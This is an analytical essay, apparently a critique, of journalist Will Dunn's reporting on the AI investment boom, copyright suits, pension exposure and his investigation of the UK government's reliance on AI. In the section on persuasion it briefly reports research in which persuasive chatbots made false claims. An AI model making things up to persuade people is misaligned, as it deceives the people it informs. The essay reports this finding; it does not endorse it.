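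Dunn reported that OpenAI could lose up to $5bn in 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9bn on revenue of $10bn, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Dunn's doubts about profit have held up better than his doubts about demand, since revenue had almost tripled in a year.

His doubts about the technology have held up worst. He described generative AI as "a system for making weird pictures, lazy sales emails and bad essays". In one survey of 2,500 workers, 77 per cent said AI tools had added to their workload. He also adopted Marcus's theory of why progress would stall, which was that models had improved quickly between 2019 and 2022 because companies fed them more and more of the internet, and companies had now used nearly all of it. Marcus may have been right that easily available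 text was running out, but developers found other ways to improve models, including training on problems with checkable answers and giving a model more time to work before it replies. Models kept improving, to the point of proving the Riemann hypothesis, and Dunn had quoted no one who expected that.

### Other people's work

Dunn thought the AI boom, unlike those in railways and radio, depended on "a land-grab on a grand scale" of other people's work. In March 2024 an interviewer asked Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, whether the company had trained its video generator, Sora, on YouTube videos. She said she wasn't sure. Dunn compared her to the product chief of a sausage company who didn't know whether its sausages contained pork. Suleyman, by then head of AI at Microsoft, said that anything on the open web had been "freeware" since the 1990s. Dunn answered by citing prosecutions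 from that period, such as those over the music-sharing service Napster, and laws against "theft by finding", under which lost property still belongs to its owner.

Dunn was right about Suleyman, because putting a work online does not give up the copyright. The comparison with theft is less exact. Copying a book does not take it away from its author, which is one reason why the law treats copying separately and allows exceptions, such as fair use in the United States. Dunn wrote that the problem "is not hard", since either the companies had helped themselves or they hadn't. That is true of whether they copied the work, but courts have spent years considering whether they were allowed to. The Irish Times' *Big Tech has been stealthily training its AI models* (2024) reported that by October 2024 the New York Times and authors including John Grisham were suing, and more than 20,000 artists and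 writers had signed a protest.

The first major rulings gave something to each side. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that Anthropic's training of a model on books was fair use but its library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle. In the same week as Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the district, found for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence. But he thought such training would often be unlawful, since models could flood the market with competing works. That November, the High Court in London rejected most of Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Getty had already dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain.

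Chhabria's concern is close to Dunn's. In *At SXSW London, politicians and Paddington's dad take to the stage*, a sketch of a technology festival, Dunn (2026) accused the industry of taking everything that people create and burying it under "derivative slop". The joke contains a legal argument, which he doesn't develop. Dunn also reported that Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, admitted the government "got it wrong" in its early attempts to protect creative work from AI companies and had not yet resolved the matter.

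Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister and later Facebook's chief lobbyist, told City AM in *UK is of 'marginal relevance'* that siding with publishers and musicians was "perfectly logical", but that a country that did so would never attract companies that build large language models. Dunn's *Nick Clegg is not sorry about the AI revolution* (2026) reports the same view in less neutral words, describing American companies that want to take artists' work without paying. It does not examine whether Clegg is right that siding with artists would keep those companies away.

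Dunn is better on Clegg's own record. Clegg wanted Britain to depend less on American technology, so Dunn asked whether he regretted that the government he served in had let Google buy DeepMind in 2014. Clegg said, "No. My answer is no." He had recently joined the board of Efekta, whose AI teaches more than 4.5 million students, mostly of high-school age, in countries such as Brazil and Rwanda. Dunn asked what the company would do if a government such as China's wanted the software to teach patriotism. Efekta's chief executive said that "those conversations have not come up".

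Regulators have started to act without waiting for the courts. In June 2026 Britain's competition authority moved to protect publishers from some of the harmful effects of AI, Lewis (2026) noted in an *Editorial* for the International Bar Association. According to the artists' blog The Trichordist, a report to the European Parliament recommends that the law presume an AI service has used a protected work unless the company proves otherwise. Under such a rule, an answer like Murati's would count against the company.

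### Nvidia, SpaceX and British pensions

On 28 August 2024 Nvidia announced that its revenue had more than doubled in a year, but the next day its shares fell by 6.4 per cent. Dunn's *How Nvidia broke the market* (2024) explains that investors had already paid for an AI revolution that had not happened, so even excellent results could disappoint them.

Nvidia's main customers were Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. In 2023 Meta and Microsoft each bought about 150,000 of its H100 chips at around $30,000 a chip, or some $4.5bn per company. The most important company in the market therefore got most of its money from the other companies at the top, whose share prices depended on hopes of profits from AI. Dunn compared this to a roulette table with nearly all the chips on one square, and thought any bad news could turn greed into fear "in an instant".

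On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost almost 17 per cent of its value, or nearly $600bn, after DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, released powerful new models (Kahn, *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, 2025). But investors' fear passed, and Nvidia was worth $4.9trn by October (American Affairs, *Understanding the LLM Bubble*, 2026).

The money also began to circulate among a smaller group of companies. Gizmodo's *Is the AI Conveyor Belt of Capital About to Stop?* describes plans for Nvidia to invest $100bn in OpenAI, for OpenAI to pay Oracle $300bn for computing power, and for Oracle to buy $40bn of chips from Nvidia. According to Semafor's *Bank of England warns of potential AI bubble* (2025), five AI-focused companies made up 30 per cent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American firms, which had not been so concentrated for 50 years.

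Diana Iovanel, an economist at Capital Economics, gave Dunn a more precise forecast than his own. She expected the bubble to grow until late 2025, when share prices would be as high relative to earnings as at the dot-com peak, and eventually to burst. The first part of her forecast came true on time. In October 2025 the Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025) found some American valuations close to that peak, though it added that AI's effect on the economy might be large enough to justify them. Early the next year the S&P 500 was still just short of its record. Shares in software firms had fallen by a third, but investors were selling them because they feared AI would destroy those firms' business, as the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* explains. Dunn's 2024 articles are about the opposite danger, that AI would not work well enough.

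Dunn told readers to care because about 10 per cent of a typical UK pension was in seven American technology companies, according to the pension provider PensionBee. If those shares fell by 80 per cent, as technology stocks did after 2000, the pension would lose about 8 per cent directly, and more if other shares fell with them. That loss would be painful but would not ruin most savers. Dunn did not advise selling, and anyone who had sold in alarm that September would have missed the rise that followed.

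He developed the argument in June 2026, on the day that Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, was due to sell $75bn of shares. Dunn (2026), in *Elon Musk is about to help himself to your retirement fund*, explains that index funds hold every company in an index, usually in proportion to its value, so £100 in a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 puts about £11 into Apple. British savers have more than £3trn in such funds. Once SpaceX joined the indices, the funds would buy its shares with savers' money, whether the savers liked Musk or not. In its prospectus, SpaceX claimed a market opportunity of $26.5trn, more than a fifth of the world's economic activity, though it had lost $5bn the year before. Dunn concluded that Musk was selling volatility, and that an exciting story now mattered more to markets than profits.

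People who work in pensions agreed about the mechanism. Pensions Expert reported that passive schemes would buy SpaceX within weeks because index providers had sped up the entry of new companies. In *SpaceX* (2026), XPS Group expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public after it. The shares quickly became volatile, opening at $150, reaching $225 and dropping sharply by July, according to The Spectator Australia.

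Dunn says less about how much of each pension is at stake. Many indices, including MSCI's, count only the shares that the public can trade, and SpaceX was selling about 4 per cent of its shares. In such an index, it would at first have about the same weight as a $75bn company rather than a $1.7trn one. Its weight would grow as insiders sold their shares.

He also overstates how hard it is for savers to avoid SpaceX. He writes that the only way is to manage all your own investments, which he rightly calls a terrible idea, since about 90 per cent of professionals who pick shares fail to beat the market. But passive funds that track the British stock market hold no SpaceX shares, and many workplace schemes offer one. A saver who switched would miss out on most of the American growth that has made index funds so popular.

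## Reporting on the British government's use of AI

*The silent coup*, which the New Statesman published on 9 April 2026, is Dunn's longest known investigation of AI. Dunn told the magazine's newsletter readers that he had spent a year interviewing ministers, officials, advisers, technologists and MPs, and that what he found had shocked him. He interviewed dozens of people, most of whom asked not to be named. He also did his own count of government contracts and peers' financial interests. He argues that the British state is quietly handing power to whoever controls large language models, and that few of those people are British.

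### What he found

The article begins in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that the United Arab Emirates would be the first country to use AI to write laws. The story amused British officials who were bringing AI into government, because an act of parliament already contained text from a language model. They emailed the story round but decided not to tell anyone about the AI text.

This is the article's most striking claim and the hardest to check. Dunn does not name the act or say how much of it the model wrote, so it could be anything from a clause that creates a criminal offence to half a sentence in a schedule. Readers therefore can't judge how far it supports his next line, "British laws are already being written by AI." Parliament also still had to pass the text. The secrecy is a better ground for complaint, since MPs did not know that a model had written part of the act.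 Marx broadened the claim a month later in *The UK Government's AI Obsession Is a Big Risk*, introducing an interview with Dunn by describing a government "using chatbots to write laws without public consultation".

Dunn also reports that officials used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in the June 2025 Spending Review, which set their budgets for several years. He concludes from this that foreign software "helps decide" how much Britain spends on schools and hospitals, but he doesn't name the software or say whether it summarised the bids or ranked them. By his count, the review mentioned AI in 38 places. He contrasts its £2bn for AI with an instruction to departments to cut spending by at least 16 per cent in real terms by 2029-30. That contrast is misleading, because the 16 per cent applied to administration budgets, which cover the cost of running departments, and the chancellor,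 Rachel Reeves, planned for departments' total spending to rise.

Dunn found more than £476m in government contracts for AI consultancy, mostly since 2022. This is small compared with the £2.17bn in consultancy awards of all kinds that he had counted in Labour's first six months or so. He also found that 60 members of the House of Lords had a declarable interest in an AI company, though this does not show that any of them acted on that interest. He does not list the contracts or the peers, or define an AI company.

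The people named in the article are stronger evidence. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, had taken advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic, and George Osborne had joined OpenAI. Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK, led the competition authority. But two months after the article, the authority moved to protect publishers from some of the effects of AI, so a regulator's former job does not determine how they will regulate.

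Some of Dunn's best material is about ignorance of AI in government. James Phillips, a neuroscientist who worked in Downing Street, warned a group of MPs in 2021 that AI models could reflect someone else's politics, and one of them asked him, "What's AI?" After ChatGPT came out, at least seven public bodies and posts competed for control of the subject. Staff at the new science and technology department could not use the AI tools they were making policy for, because their superiors feared that the Cabinet Office, which shared their server, might see embarrassing questions. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, sat through three hours of Commons speeches full of the same chatbot phrases, including "I rise to speak", which members of the US Congress use to begin their speeches.

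### Why ministers wanted AI

Dunn traces the Labour government's commitment to AI back to a cabinet meeting in November 2024. Ministers had been in office for a few months and had very little money. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, introduced Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who told them that AI could bring economic growth and take over much of the civil service's administrative work. Simon Case, then cabinet secretary, remembered "real enthusiasm" in the room. Ministers had found governing hard, and they saw AI as a possible way out of their difficulties.

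In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, put the savings from AI at £37bn a year. In 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, spoke of "a £45bn jackpot", but that was an estimate of what the public sector could gain from digital technology in general, including AI. Only the lower figure could have impressed the cabinet in November 2024, because Kyle had not yet spoken. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who advised Starmer, had already warned that AI could not simply fill "holes" in government. To find the savings, ministers would have to dismantle and rebuild parts of the state. According to Dunn, the cabinet did not discuss what that would involve.

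Dunn notes that most of the institute's money comes from the foundation of Larry Ellison, who made his fortune from the software company Oracle. But he does not think the money has bought Blair's enthusiasm for AI. In an interview about the article, he said that people who knew the institute well had told him Blair sincerely believed in the technology.

Dunn's other explanation starts with Dominic Cummings, who became Boris Johnson's chief adviser in 2019 and wore an OpenAI T-shirt on his first day in Downing Street. Cummings wanted to weaken the civil service's influence over ministers. A former senior official told Dunn that in the 1990s every document and phone call reached ministers through civil servants, who had a "monopoly on advice". Cummings set up a data team, 10DS, under the technologist Laura Gilbert, to give the prime minister information directly. A senior official's claim could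 then be checked against the figures while the official was still in the room.

This is the most original part of the article. Dunn explains that AI appealed to Conservative and Labour advisers who agreed on little else because it offered ministers more power as well as lower costs. The link between the data team and chatbots is looser than he suggests, because Cummings left Downing Street two years before ChatGPT came out. Gilbert's team also differed from OpenAI in an important way, because it worked for the prime minister. If Dunn is right, ministers have escaped officials they distrusted by relying on companies that are harder to dismiss.

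### The argument about sovereignty

Dunn argues that power is passing to whoever controls AI models, because governments think by reading and writing, and officials are now handing that work to the models. He adds that American and Chinese companies build the models, that those who control a model can give it political opinions, and that the models are very persuasive.

Dunn overstates the dependence on America and China. He writes that all AI products rest on American or Chinese models, but later mentions Mistral, a French one. He uses it to make a good comparison between France, which built its own nuclear deterrent and its own language model, and Britain, which leases its Trident missiles from the US Navy and let Google buy DeepMind for £400m. A government can also run a freely published model on its own computers, where the developer can't change it or switch it off, though any bias from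 training would remain.

There is good evidence that owners can give a model political opinions. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, had been instructed to avoid "woke" answers. Chinese law requires AI products, including DeepSeek, which many British businesses use, to uphold "core socialist values". Dunn watched a demonstration of teaching software sold to Chinese schools, in which an avatar and a student discussed how well the city government was doing. Outsiders can influence models too. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked four popular chatbots hundreds of questions about the war in Ukraine, and nearly a fifth of the answers cited Russian state media or sources linked to Russian intelligence.

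Dunn also cites an answer ChatGPT gave a reporter in January 2026, after American forces went into Venezuela, that no invasion had taken place. This is a poor example of bias, because the model's training data probably ended before the attack, which would make the answer out of date rather than political. None of his examples shows a biased model changing a decision by the British government.

Dunn has better evidence of political pressure on the developers. The Trump administration issued an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It also declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it normally applies to Chinese companies, after Anthropic resisted its demands. Neither step is evidence that a model's answers changed. But a British department that relies on an American model also depends on the supplier's relationship with the US government, and British voters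 have no say in that.

None of the people Dunn put his concerns to said the concerns were baseless. Case asked "why on Earth" anyone would resist a technology that could save so much time in drafting laws. Ryan Wain of the Tony Blair Institute said the AI revolution was no "tech fantasy" and that Britain should embrace it without hesitation. A Downing Street spokesperson agreed that Britain should develop as much of its own capability as it could, but said "you can't seal your borders off" and that it needed a stronger partnership with the United States.

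Dunn answers Case's point about time by quoting Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics: "Writing is thinking. Reading is thinking." On this view, the time Case wants to save is time the government spends thinking. A court case decades from now may depend on one word in an act, so somebody should choose that word with care.

This makes the old way of governing sound better than it was. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) says she has more than once seen "four blokes from the same school" make policy overnight in Downing Street over pizza and beer. She also describes the probation reform of 2014, a policy written without language models, under which the government paid private companies to reduce reoffending. The figures took two years to arrive, and nobody could tell which company deserved the credit. Ending the contracts early cost taxpayers another £467m.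 Gilbert's examples are a good reason to want better tools, but they don't settle who should own them.

### How well chatbots persuade

Dunn calls the chatbot "a persuasion machine", citing a study of conversations with nearly 80,000 British people, apparently Hackenburg and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Kobi Hackenburg, the lead researcher, told him that conversations persuade people much better than static messages do, which is why parties send canvassers to knock on doors. The chatbots in the study were persuasive but also made things up. Dunn suggests that a model may learn that false claims work better, or may run out of true claims and start making false ones.

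Later experiments produced stronger results. In June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI was more persuasive than human experts in written conversations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real British petitions, and counted only those who completed every step. The chatbots had a sizeable effect on people's actions as well as their opinions. The AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton reportedly raised a related question with a Cabinet Office minister, saying that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol "just from tweeting" and asking what a superintelligence on Twitter could get people to do.

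In these experiments, however, the researchers told the chatbots to persuade. An official who asks for a summary of a briefing has not done that, and Dunn describes the danger of a hidden bias in everyday use. Such a bias may be harder to resist because it is hidden. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people were harder to persuade when they knew a chatbot was trying to persuade them, and the estimates pointed that way on all 60 British policy issues in the study. But the researchers had told this chatbot to persuade too, so the result does not show how far a biased summary would sway an official who had not asked for an opinion.

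Persuasion may not even be necessary, because an official who asks software to summarize a long report in one page never sees what it left out. This is the stronger form of Dunn's argument, but he doesn't provide the different evidence it needs, such as a comparison of AI summaries with the original documents.

### Lock-in and Brexit

In May 2026 Dunn discussed the article with Paris Marx on Tech Won't Save Us, a podcast critical of the technology industry. According to a machine-made transcript, StationLM's *The UK Government's AI Obsession is a Big Risk w/ Will Dunn* (2026), he said the most immediate risk was vendor lock-in, which he had already found in HMRC's contract with Fujitsu. Some companies had charged the government just £1 at first, he said, and by the time the price went up, a replacement would take five or ten years. Dunn thought AI was especially risky in this respect because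 the companies were selling it at a loss and their investors would want the money back.

Lock-in is a more convincing danger than political manipulation, because it can happen even if the supplier only wants to make money. How serious it becomes depends on what departments buy. A system that a company has built around a department's own data is harder to replace than a general-purpose chatbot, which the department can swap for another fairly easily.

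Dunn also compared AI with Brexit. He joked that Britain had argued long and bitterly over whether people in Brussels should help write its laws, then brought in a machine to do it without asking anyone. This works better as a joke than as an analogy, because EU law could bind Britain while it was a member even if Parliament disagreed, but a chatbot's draft has no force until Parliament passes it. His other comparison is closer. Brexit's supporters said that everything was about to change for the better, so nobody needed to worry about how farmers would sell their produce across the Channel. Dunn heard something similar from AI enthusiasts in government when he asked about energy and copyright.

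Dunn was fairer to the technology on the podcast than in his article, *The silent coup*. He described a department that received thousands of letters a year and took so long to sort them by urgency that some senders died before it replied. Officials built an AI tool to read the letters, and a person who worked on it told Dunn it was life-changing. He also thought transcription software could save the courts a lot of time. Neither example is in the article, though both would have helped readers see why sensible officials like AI.

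### Ministers on stage

Dunn's June sketch of SXSW London describes ministers avoiding the kind of questions he had been asking. The trade minister, Chris Bryant, interviewed the actor Hugh Bonneville about soft power, and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, interviewed Steven Knight, the writer of *Peaky Blinders*. Dunn found it odd to see a prominent politician asking questions instead of answering them. Many speakers predicted that AI would transform education, art or national security, but none discussed it long enough to worry the audience. Knight was blunter, and wondered why companies that used his work seemed to escape "any sort of moral judgement".

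Dunn had imagined a prime minister in thrall to a chatbot well before he investigated the British government's enthusiasm for them. In his short story *The AI that solved climate change* (Dunn, 2023), an unpopular prime minister spends his evenings talking to a language model called Tom, hoping for a miracle and a job in California. Tom's solution is about 2,000 sheets of policy, including bans on meat and golf, and the furious prime minister starts pulling out the cables. The story is less one-sided than the investigation, because the machine may well be right and the elected politician refuses to listen.

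### Policy after Starmer

The government and the AI companies do not seem to have replied publicly in any detail to *The silent coup*. The magazine's editor, Tom McTague, interviewed Dunn about it in a New Statesman podcast episode, *AI is embedded in the British state*. A reader, Simon Riley, made one of the better objections in the comments under the article. He argued that owning DeepMind would not have given Britain control, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have carried on if the government had told DeepMind to slow down. Only an international agreement led by the United States and China, he said, could change that. Riley is right about the race between companies, but a British-owned model could still have reduced the government's dependence on foreign suppliers for its own work.

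Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, has moved AI closer to the centre of government. In July 2026 he set up a taskforce to lead the adoption of AI across the public sector, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Its chair is Vallance, who had introduced Hassabis to Starmer's cabinet. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now attends cabinet. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised machines that leave human beings in charge, and new laws "wherever necessary".

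Ministers have also begun to talk about sovereignty much as Dunn does. "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas," Narayan said in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published in October. The plan adds £60m to a fund that invests in British AI companies and includes a biosecurity laboratory that will receive up to £200m in credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic, a gift that could also win the companies a customer. Darling (2026), in *Who owns the future?*, used freedom of information requests to show that more than a third of the companies backed by the government's flagship AI fund were American-owned.

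On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Dunn had found such expectations "quasi-religious" when he heard them from officials, though he admitted to Marx that he didn't know enough to say they were wrong. They look less eccentric now that the prime minister shares them. Burnham's proposed guardrails would make developers more open about risks and let independent experts check their work, but would not require a government to disclose that a language model had helped to write one of its laws.
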